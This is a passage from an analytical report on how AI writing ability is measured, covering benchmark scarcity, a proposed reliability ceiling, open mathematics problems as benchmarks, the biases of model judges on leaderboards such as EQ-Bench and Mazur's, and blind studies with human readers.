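The largest gap was in reviewing work, which includes finding faults in code or commenting on the tone of an email. The two benchmarks for generation were WritingBench, which a model judge scores, and the creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes.

These results support the claim that writing tests are scarce, but they fit less well with the claim that this is because writing is hard to check. Miller and Tang class data structuring as objective, yet they found no widely used benchmark for it. A program could easily check, for example, whether a model has converted a list of references from one citation style to another. Presumably nobody thought the skill impressive enough to advertise, so prestige and commercial interest also affect the supply of tests.

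The shares are rough, because they come from one company's users, who include many programmers, and two people did the sorting. The study also started from a list of occupational tasks, which doesn't include questions such as whether to leave a marriage, so personal advice isn't one of the six uses. The study dates from August 2025 and its scores from that May. It shows where tests were missing at that time, but not how fast the untested skills were improving.

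### Whether writing has a lower ceiling

There may be another reason for flat writing scores. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, however large it is, and that this maximum is lower for writing than for mathematics. The ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty that the request removes. A sum such as 17 × 23 settles its own answer, so R* is 1.

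Suppose a couple asks for a wedding toast, and eight toasts are equally likely to be the one they want. Picking out one of eight takes three yes-or-no questions. If the wording of the request rules out four toasts, it answers one of the three questions, and R* is 1/3. Knowing the couple's taste might answer a second question and raise R* to 2/3. If the couple have no settled preference between the last two toasts, R* cannot rise above 2/3, whatever else is known. Majumdar calls a gap resolvable if more information could close it, and subjective if there is no settled preference to discover. On this account, medical diagnosis has only a resolvable gap, because more tests could in principle settle it, while creative writing and open-ended advice also have a subjective gap.

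Majumdar plots the best scores on code, mathematics, question-answering and writing benchmarks against the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which is high when the top five models score almost the same. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all have near-perfect top scores. Nearly all the writing benchmarks also have a high index, but most of their top scores are well below the maximum. On ambiguous question-answering sets such as Natural Questions, the top models also have similar scores well below the maximum. Scores are high on some simpler factual sets, but the top models are more spread out.

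A ceiling would produce that pattern, but so would a halt in progress, or judges who miss the differences between models.

The formula has a more basic problem as a theory of writing quality, because it concerns how well a model can hit one particular target, and many different toasts may be equally good. Majumdar recognizes this for code, where countless programs do the same job, and counts all programs that pass the tests as the same answer. This returns the ceiling for code to 1. Writing can be treated the same way. If the couple would be delighted with any of the four toasts that fit their request, a model that produces one of them has succeeded completely. The limit on the score then comes from disagreement among readers about which toasts are good, not from the number of good toasts.

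Disagreement does limit some scores. If 30% of readers always prefer a plainer style than a model's, the model can win at most 70% of votes against a plainer rival, however much it improves. Disagreement affects tests that compare the output with a single reference answer even more, and Majumdar proves that under exact matching the scores will vary from one run to the next even if the models don't change. However, a limit on the score explains a plateau only if models have come close to it. Giving professional writers the same requests under the same scoring could test this. If they score no higher than the models, the ceiling is a good explanation. If they score much higher, the models have room to improve and something else explains the plateau. Complaints that AI prose is worse than that of good human writers suggest that the professionals would score much higher, at least with the readers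 who complain.

Another part of Majumdar's argument, if correct, would mean the lag is real. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each depends on those before it. In code, most mistakes, such as an unclosed bracket, break a nearby rule, so a checker can catch them early. In a poem, whether a word is right may depend on lines not yet written, so an early mistake can spoil the whole poem, and no check on the unfinished text will reveal it. Majumdar's measurements fit this argument. They show links between neighboring tokens in code and mathematics, and more widely spread links in news summaries and stories. But they cover stretches of only 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, too short to show whether a story holds together. The argument also applies best to a model that writes straight through without revising. A model that finishes a draft, rereads it and rewrites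 it can use checks on the complete text.

### Open problems as the measure

When AI models outgrow existing mathematics tests, mathematicians can test them on unsolved problems. After AI matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, exam questions could no longer measure much progress, and testers turned to questions that no human had answered. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, either by AI or during the surge of work that AI prompted. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

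Open problems avoid the two main faults of SWE-bench Verified. A model cannot have memorized a proof that did not exist, and models are not close to a maximum score. Open problems also don't require a judge who is better at mathematics than the model, because Lean can check the proofs.

The success rate is harder to interpret, since it depends on who chose the problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, 63% of them solved in full and another 27% in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them, whereas an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

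*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead gives every model the same problems and the same budget. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who keeps a public list of Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). This low figure is compatible with djbinder's high one because Bloom picked hard problems that AI had failed to solve in several months of attempts, while djbinder's list includes the ones it did solve. This benchmark will also become less useful, because solutions will eventually get into training data, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* concedes.

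The number of solved problems also may not be a valid measure. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from open to solved, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had linked those solutions to the list. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, a website called Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions from volunteers' AI agents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some were correct proofs of questions that had been mistranslated into Lean, and that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and had never been famous.

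Mathematics has no automatic way to mark which problems matter, so somebody has to decide. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the "top 500" open problems among OpenAI's results, but that ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which used language models to compare problems in pairs. The proofs can be checked, but their importance here rests on the opinion of model judges. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a letter objecting to any use of open problems as a benchmark. They warned that it could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, Hindustan Times reports. If they are right, the count shows rapid progress at proving theorems but little about the parts of a mathematician's work that resemble judgment and explanation.

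Writing has no comparable list of tasks that people have long tried and failed to complete, and whose completion a machine could confirm. A literary prize is perhaps the closest equivalent, but its judges rely on taste, and they choose the best entry of the year whether or not it is better than last year's. As models improve, harder mathematics problems can still measure their progress, but progress in writing can't be measured past the point where judges no longer agree on what is better. Part of the apparent gap would widen for this reason alone, even if both skills were improving at the same speed.

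Popular benchmarks show that mathematics has advanced enormously, and that coding has too, though it is unclear how much of the later gain in coding comes from memorization. They don't include an equally trustworthy record of writing by old and new models, which would be needed to show that writing has advanced less. Some writing leaderboards cover several generations of models, but most rely on models as judges, so their value as evidence depends on how reliably those models judge writing.

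## Writing leaderboards scored by language models

Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark and Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing are two well-known leaderboards that rank AI models by their fiction. On both, other language models grade the stories. EQ-Bench scores have risen steeply over the past few generations of models, which is hard to reconcile with the plateau that Romero described. Either readers have overlooked an improvement or the scores have risen more than the writing has improved.

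### Mazur's ten required elements

In the original version of Mazur's benchmark, each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a core concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models then marked each story using a rubric of 16 questions. A model's score was its stories' average mark on a scale from 0 to 10.

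According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the rubric covered character development, plot, atmosphere, storytelling craft, originality, cohesion, and how well the story integrated each of the ten elements. It appears to have had six questions about craft and ten about the elements. If all 16 counted equally, the questions about the elements made up 62.5% of the score.

Averaging ten element scores with six craft scores dilutes any improvement in the writing. A story that gets 9 for every element and 6 for every craft question averages (10 × 9 + 6 × 6) / 16 = 7.9. Raising its craft scores from 6 to 8 would bring the average to 8.6. Raising its element scores from 9 to 10 instead would bring it to 8.5.

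The strongest models finished close together. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 8.18 and GPT-5 at 8.60, with two other OpenAI models in between. GPT-5's lead of 0.42 could come from a gain of 1.1 points on every craft question or of 0.7 points on every element, and the average alone doesn't show which. This ambiguity is a bigger concern than chance. If the marks for one model's stories had a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 500 marks would have a 95% margin of error below 0.1.

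Epoch AI grades the benchmark "Flawed" but gives no reason next to the grade. The grade is not rare. Three of the four new benchmark verdicts that Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 were "Flawed".

Mazur has since dropped the marks out of 10. Model judges now compare two stories that use the same ten elements, and a statistical method dating back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone turns the results into ratings. It assumes that the quality of each model's stories varies around a typical level, and finds the levels that best fit the comparisons. In April 2026, the ratings of 23 models ranged from −5.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.4 took the first two places at two different reasoning settings, with ratings of 4.0 and 3.6 and overlapping 95% intervals. The method therefore separates strong models from weak ones much better than it ranks the leaders.

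The new ratings always average zero, so they change whenever the group of models changes. Suppose three models have ratings of −1, 0 and 1, and a fourth arrives that is 4 points better than the middle one. The four would average 1, so every rating falls by 1 and the older models drop to −2, −1 and 0, although their stories are the same. This is also why Epoch AI's index cannot use such ratings. The difference between two models' ratings is still meaningful, so the ratings could show progress if old models stayed in the group. But by April 2026 neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 was in the group.

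### How EQ-Bench arrives at a score

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, now in its third version, gives every model 32 prompts. Each model answers each prompt three times, producing 96 pieces, according to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogs benchmarks. The prompts specify a genre, characters, a setting and a style, such as a noir romance at Coney Island in 1937. Many test things that models do badly, such as humor, romance and keeping track of where people are in a room. According to Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, Paech reasons that exposing weaknesses gives the judge more evidence to base its scores on.

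The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, first marks each piece on its own against 22 criteria, and EQ-Bench combines the marks into a score out of 100. The judge also writes a critique. In EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs*, the critique of an early GPT-4 story in the style of Isaac Asimov calls the prose functional but lacking in Asimov's precision and clarity.

The leaderboard's main ranking comes from a second round, because the marks out of 100 barely separate the best models. The judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt, picks a winner on each of several criteria, such as originality and avoiding clichés, and records the margin with one to five plus signs. Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo, turns these results into ratings, with big wins counting for more than narrow ones. Each model starts with a rough rating based on its marks and is then compared with models ranked near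 it until the ratings settle.

Judges tend to favor one position and longer texts, so EQ-Bench shows each pair in both orders and cuts every text at 4,000 characters. Two of the criteria penalize verbosity and "poetic overload". *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 1,102 words for 320 stories by the top ten models. Since 4,000 characters is only about 700 words, the judge would not see how a typical story ends.

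EQ-Bench has no correction for some of its judge's biases. Its documentation, which Wombatech quotes, acknowledges that the judge may favor its own outputs, that it marks erotica down severely, and that it probably has other stylistic biases that readers don't share. Paech urges people to read the sample stories for themselves.

EQ-Bench also changed its judge from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. Sui and colleagues found that EQ-Bench had updated the marks out of 100 after the switch, but not most of the Elo ratings. Part of the difference between an old model's rating and a new one's may therefore come from the change of judge.

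The top models' scores out of 100 are too close to rank them. Sui and colleagues report 83.8 for GPT-5.2, 82.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 82.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one story per prompt, the 95% margins are 1.2 to 1.7 points, so chance could account for the order. The Elo ratings are further apart. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 2216, followed by GPT-5.5 with 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1991, according to EVY's *best llms for writing*, a page from a company that sells a writing assistant. Those gaps reflect differences in writing quality only if the judge is good at assessing it.

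### How often model judges agree with readers

The largest check on model judges of stories is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which uses 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, with evidence of which story in each pair people preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, EQ-Bench's former judge, was the best general-purpose model, picking the preferred story 73% of the time. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences from examples, on 43,827 other pairs. These reached 78%. In an online study with new AI-written stories, the reward models' rankings were also closer to people's than the general-purpose judges' rankings were.

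Judges did much worse in *Beyond Correctness*, averaging the 53.9% accuracy mentioned earlier. Its 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, cover 51 kinds of creative writing. The researchers removed texts with objective defects, about 15% of the data, and matched each pair for length. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored the texts from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of its three evaluators agreed on which text was better.

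When neither errors nor length could separate the texts, the judges had to rely mostly on taste, and they did barely better than guessing. This suggests that much of the 73% on LitBench came from distinguishing competent stories from clumsy ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, judges and readers.

Researchers still used both collections in 2026. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 of the matched pairs to test judges on longer texts, with a median length of about 2,200 tokens. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests newer reward models on LitBench, where it shows them every pair in both orders, and on 1,959 pairs from the separate Writing Quality Benchmark.

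People disagree about prose too, which limits how often any judge can match them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects results from an earlier study in which experts passed or failed stories on separate criteria. It gives their agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is how often two experts agree and c is how often they would agree by luck. Kappa was 0.39 for structure and for pacing, and 0.27 for coherence. If half the stories pass, c is 0.5, and these values mean that two experts agreed on about 64% to 70% of the stories.

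Suppose each expert independently gives the right verdict with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so their observed agreement puts a between 0.76 and 0.81. A perfect judge would therefore match a single expert only 76% to 81% of the time. By this standard 73% is respectable but 53.9% is not, especially since the researchers had kept only pairs on which most evaluators agreed.

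This calculation treats disagreement as error. If tastes differ, no verdict is right, and asking the judge again won't help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a training study that uses EQ-Bench, also runs its own writing comparisons and has the judge repeat them seven times. The repeats average out the judge's random variation, but the study acknowledges that they cannot remove real ambiguity about which text is better.

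A judge with 73% accuracy would be reliable enough to support some of EQ-Bench's gaps between models, but not others. If the scores are treated as ordinary Elo, the 33-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 means that GPT-5.5 wins 55% of comparisons. The judge could produce this result from two equally good models if it recognized the better text 78% of the time when GPT-5.5 wrote it and 68% of the time when Sonnet did. The 192-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 means that Opus wins 75% of comparisons. To produce that from equal models, the judge would have to recognize the better text 98% of the time when Opus wrote it and only 48% of the time when GPT-5.5 did. Bias could therefore account for some of Opus's lead, but probably not all of it. These figures are rough because EQ-Bench gives extra weight to big wins, which ordinary Elo does not.

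### What the judges reward

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, splits a judge's preference into desirability and amount of information. Desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, does not depend on length, but the amount of information does. Cutting all texts to 4,000 characters makes them equally long, but a writer can still pack more images and incidents into the same space. If a judge prefers longer answers because they contain more, it may prefer crowded prose for the same reason.

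Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, accuses EQ-Bench of rewarding this kind of writing. It claims that many leading AI companies have found the scores "often negatively correlated with good creative writing". It also says that in its own tests, EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time.

One of Surge AI's examples is a request for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model then ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a story that had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ran on until the main character had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several expert judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's automatic judge strongly preferred the first story, giving it 28 plus signs across seven criteria, including coherence and following instructions.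 Gemini's story got three, all for avoiding verbosity and poetic overload, the criteria meant to catch overwriting.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in automatic judges failing, and it runs a competing leaderboard with human judges. It chose the examples, and its phrase "as little as" suggests that it reported the lowest of several figures. It does not state how many comparisons that figure covers. It also tested the older judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *LitBench* found that the same model was right 73% of the time. Both figures could be correct, because many of the Reddit pairs probably include one story that is plainly weaker. Two strong models both write fluent stories, and a judge that favors literary devices may choose the one that overuses them.

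Sui and colleagues provide independent evidence from a test of EQ-Bench's current judge on human-written stories, all between 2,000 and 3,000 words long.

| Stories | Number | Mark out of 100 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, same length range | 23 | 84.3 | 1.8 |
| Top ten models, all lengths | 320 | 81.9 | 0.6 |
| *The New Yorker* | 53 | 78.6 | 4.3 |
| Amateurs, curated collection | 41 | 60.9 | 3.1 |
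| Amateurs, uncurated website | 31 | 45.8 | 4.2 |

The judge ranked the three human groups in the order most readers would expect, with wide gaps between them. It also ranked the top ten models, as a group, above *The New Yorker*, but by a margin small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's lead is harder to dismiss. The magazine stories were at a disadvantage because the criteria include following instructions and the stories weren't written for EQ-Bench's prompts. Still, the judge seems able to tell bad fiction from competent fiction, but much less able to tell competent from excellent. EQ-Bench should therefore measure models' early progress fairly well but their later progress poorly.

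Sui and colleagues think the missing quality is tension, which none of the 22 criteria measures directly. They built a measure called 100-Endings. After each sentence of a story, a language model guesses 100 times how the story will end, and a second model checks the guesses against what happens. The share of wrong guesses shows how unpredictable the story still is. In the last fifth of the stories, 61% of guesses were wrong for *New Yorker* fiction, compared with 22% for the top ten models and 31% to 38% for the amateurs.

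Nonsense is also hard to predict, so a story can be unpredictable without being tense. Five expert readers' ratings of the tension in six stories had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measure, but with so few stories that could easily be chance. The checks on the second model were stronger. The model agreed with the majority of human readers on 68% of 600 endings, compared with 71% agreement between two human readers.

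The experiment also showed that the marks respond little to this quality. Sui and colleagues had models adapt the structure of a published story into a detailed plan and write from that plan. Wrong guesses late in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories rose from 14% to 34%. The model's mark rose from 82.0 to 85.0, enough for first place but within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also became less predictable late in their stories, but their marks fell slightly. If future models learned to sustain tension, EQ-Bench would therefore hardly register the improvement, which is the kind of failure the measurement explanation requires.

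Judges may also favor their own text, but this is hard to prove because high marks for stories by the judge's own model could reflect bias or good writing. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, criticize existing measures for confusing the two. Judgemark, a separate benchmark that scores model judges of creative writing, tries to distinguish them by reporting how far a judge's mark for its own model departs from the predicted mark (EQ-Bench, *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*). A Claude model judges the current leaderboard, and Claude models held two of the top three places in April 2026. But the same judge gave GPT-5.2 a higher mark than Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so favoritism toward its own family can't fully explain the rankings.

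There is better evidence that model judges generally prefer AI writing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reanalyzed 718 short stories, some by people and some by models. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters scored the AI stories only 0.01 points higher on average than the human ones. A GPT judge scored them 0.83 points higher, even though its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. The bias also passes from one judge to another. A new judge trained on model judges' ratings, with some corrections, still favored the AI stories by 0.51 points.

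If newer models write more in the favored style, the bias could have a large effect on a leaderboard. A bias of 0.83 points on a 1-to-5 scale equals about 2 points on Mazur's 0-to-10 scale, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 were 0.42 points apart.

Judges who read one or two stories at a time also cannot notice that a model keeps writing the same one. Schapiro and colleagues asked models to list words as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 had the best average score, but 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar". On a separate test of everyday open-ended requests, models with more general knowledge gave less varied answers. Someone who uses a model every day will notice this repetition and may call the writing bad, even though each story would get a high mark.

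### Old and new models on the same boards

Schapiro and colleagues list scores from both leaderboards alongside ratings from the public's votes in the creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena. The scores for four OpenAI models cover several years of development:

| Model | Mazur, 0–10 | EQ-Bench, Elo | Chatbot Arena, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 519 | 1187 |
| GPT-4o | 8.18 | 1484 | 1423 |
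| GPT-5 | 8.60 | 1301 | 1376 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 2019 | 1429 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on Mazur's benchmark but lower on the other two. If the public and EQ-Bench's judge are right, writing got worse while other skills improved. Altman later admitted that this had happened with GPT-5.2. Mazur's benchmark may not have shown the decline because so much of the score depends on including the required elements, which would favor a model that is better at following instructions.

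The disagreement is larger for GPT-5.4, which leads GPT-4o by 535 points on EQ-Bench but only 6 on Chatbot Arena. Because the two leaderboards use different scales, each lead can be compared with the earlier gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, which was 965 points on EQ-Bench and 236 on Chatbot Arena. GPT-5.4's lead is about 55% of that gain on EQ-Bench and less than 3% on Chatbot Arena. The plateau that Romero described appears in the public's votes on Chatbot Arena but not in the EQ-Bench scores.

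EQ-Bench's judge may prefer the style of newer models, which could explain this, as could the change of judge. Random mistakes by the judge do not explain it, since they would make EQ-Bench's gains look smaller. The voters may also be at fault. Surge AI argues that people on such sites often spend only seconds on each comparison and reward a strong first impression. They could clearly tell GPT-4o from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they may be unable to tell good writing from better writing. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times, so the two boards may have rated different versions.

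Writing scores tend to be higher for models that know more. Schapiro and colleagues compared the leaderboards with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.87 for Chatbot Arena, 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.47 for Mazur's benchmark. These correlations don't establish that writing keeps up with other skills, because they cover small and large models together, and small models are worse at nearly everything. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 75% to 88%, while the public's rating of the writing hardly moved.

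## Writing judged by human readers

On public voting sites, GPT-5.4's writing ranks barely ahead of GPT-4o's, but voters may read for only a few seconds. Other tests had people read more carefully, usually without telling them which texts a model wrote. Most of these tests compare AI with human writers on a single date. They show which readers find AI prose weak and under what conditions, but not how quickly it is improving.

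### Trained writers and ordinary readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of the passage to write, which could be up to 450 words long. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of human and AI passages blind. No writer judged their own work.

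In a second round, the researchers took 30 of the authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on each one's complete works.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, on match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Ordinary readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |
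| Ordinary readers, on match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if p is the share of choices that went to AI,

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning therefore corresponds to 74% of choices, or about three to one. The same formula gives the percentages for the prompted models in the table.

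*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with different figures. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards. These figures count the majority vote of three experts on each pair, which magnifies a preference. If each expert independently chooses the human passage 73.5% of the time, a majority of the three will choose it about 83% of the time.

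The trained writers and the prompted models had the same instructions and the same judges, and the experts chose the writers' work nearly three-quarters of the time. So, at least for expert readers, these models were well short of any ceiling of the kind Majumdar proposed.

Fine-tuning then produced a large improvement without any way to score the quality of prose. GPT-4o learned to turn summaries of passages into the original passages, at a median cost of $81 per author. This suggests that its usual style was holding it back more than a lack of ability. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés had partly explained why experts disliked the detectable passages, but they had no measurable effect after fine-tuning. The result is easier to reconcile with neglect of AI writing than with the idea that it can't improve until somebody finds a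 way to check it.

The result is narrow, though. The summaries supplied the events of each passage, and 450 words are too few to test a plot. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuning used an average of 583 times as much text as the prompts. The study also had only 30 fine-tuned passages, each paired with three human ones. The 95% interval for the experts' preference on quality runs from about 52% to 63%, so they may have preferred the fine-tuned model only slightly.

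The ordinary readers' preference for AI prose is harder to dismiss. They barely agreed with one another on quality, with a kappa of 0.08, meaning two of them chose the same passage about 55% of the time when chance alone would give 51%. The trained writers' kappa was 0.41. But random mistakes can only pull a preference toward 50%, so they can't explain why the ordinary readers fell on the opposite side of 50% from the trained writers. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, ordinary readers tended to explain their choices by praising passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while the trained writers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Part of the apparent lag in writing may therefore depend on who is judging, since prose that disappoints a novelist may already please most other people.

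### Newer models and longer texts

A New York Times quiz tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a much larger audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and that 54% of their preferences went to the AI passages. With so many readers, chance in the voting is negligible, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the model received each human passage and wrote its own version, so it didn't have to invent the scene. The vote was even for the pair with an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*.

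The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has run a similar contest twice, which gives a rough view of change over time. His *AI writing results* (2023) compared four very short stories by published authors with four by AI, and between 374 and 911 people voted on each story. AI wrote two of the three highest-rated stories, but the published authors did better overall. The model was ChatGPT 4, according to his *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2025).

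Two years later, AI faced stronger human writers. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them, each wrote a story, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four. More than 1,100 people rated each story. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones and that one of them came first. The voters identified the source of three stories correctly and three wrongly, and were undecided on the other two.

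AI seems to have gained on the human authors between the rounds, which is evidence against a complete plateau. The size of the gain is unknown because the authors, prompts and voters all changed. Lawrence also points out that the human contestants usually write long series of novels, while AI does best at very short stories like those in the contest and fails at longer work. Lawrence chose that length to test AI near the point where it begins to fail, and is certain that people would win a contest of 20,000-word novellas.

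*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of longer texts, using openings of about 8,000 words from 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Fifteen keen readers compared the published English translations with versions that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had produced together, with two readers for each book. After reading both versions in full, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 80%), so the preference could be due to chance. At least a day later, they compared the same texts in pieces of about 300 words and chose the human version 522 times out of 772 (68%). This preference was statistically significant even after allowing for the small number of readers and books.

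Readers gave 54% of the AI translations a high score for wanting to read on, compared with 66% of the human ones, and most did not find the AI translations bad. The AI versions were also less consistent. Readers' highlights of good and poor phrasing varied more within a single book. But every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including model judges, favored the AI translations.

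The human translations did no better against the AI translations over 8,000 words than over 300. This is only weak evidence against the idea that short samples make AI writing look better than it is, because the readers had already read both versions in full when they compared the short pieces. More importantly, length should hurt AI most when it has to plan a story, and here the original novelist had supplied the plot, the characters and the order of events.

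Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text complicate all such tests. Ferstler and colleagues' readers identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases, but they tended to prefer the version they thought was human. Believing a text was human may have made them like it more, or they may have assumed that the better text was human. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested the effect of authorship labels in a preregistered experiment with about 250 readers. The average rating was 4.72 for stories labeled as human, 4.52 for those labeled as AI, and 4.37 for those without a label. Chance could explain all of these differences, but the experiment was too small to rule out a penalty of up to about 0.6 points for the AI label, so blind reading remains the safer method.

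### Successive models before human judges

Hemingway-bench, Surge AI's competitor to the EQ-Bench leaderboard, has human experts compare writing by models from several generations. The judges include professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. Some prompts are typical requests to AI, such as a bedtime story, a business document or an email to a landlord. Others are deliberately hard, such as a request for something in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. For the launch, the judges made over 5,000 blind comparisons, scoring each text overall and on eight narrower qualities, including humor and how well it met the user's unstated needs. Surge AI reports that Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places.

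By August 2026, Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* had ranked 35 models. The last column of the table below shows how often the later model would beat the earlier one if the ratings work like ordinary Elo.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 885 | Kimi K3, 1066 | 181 | 74% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 955 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1061 | 106 | 65% |
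| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 1015 | Claude Opus 5, 1055 | 40 | 56% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 1053 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 1075 | 22 | 53% |

The models that began furthest behind gained the most. Progress was slower at the top of the board, and the margins of error for the two Gemini models overlap. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 had ratings of 1046, 1038, 1038 and 1055, which are too close to show any progress over four releases. But a different Claude model, Fable 5, reached 1118. That is 65 points above Gemini 3 Flash, a leader at launch, and implies that Fable 5 would win about 59% of comparisons between the two. Professional writers therefore see newer models writing better, though often by modest margins.

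The upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, from 76.8% to 97.0%. The two gains can be put in a similar form by treating each coding problem as a contest between the models, with a tie whenever both succeed or both fail. If a tie counts as half a win, the newer model's win rate is

0.5 + (0.970 − 0.768) / 2 = 0.601

or 60%, compared with 56% for writing. On this measure the lag almost disappears. But the coding test's ceiling and memorized answers may distort one figure, and the judges' mistakes the other, so the similarity doesn't establish that the two skills improved equally.

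Hemingway-bench, like the automatic leaderboards, may miss how alike AI stories are. One of its prompts asks for a story about a man who helps an elderly neighbor search for a lost cat and begins to suspect there is no cat. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's story, calling it original, and criticized Gemini 3 Flash's for common tropes. Yet in both stories the neighbor wears a cardigan, the cat is orange, the man searches the hydrangeas, and he notices no food bowls or scratches on the screen door.

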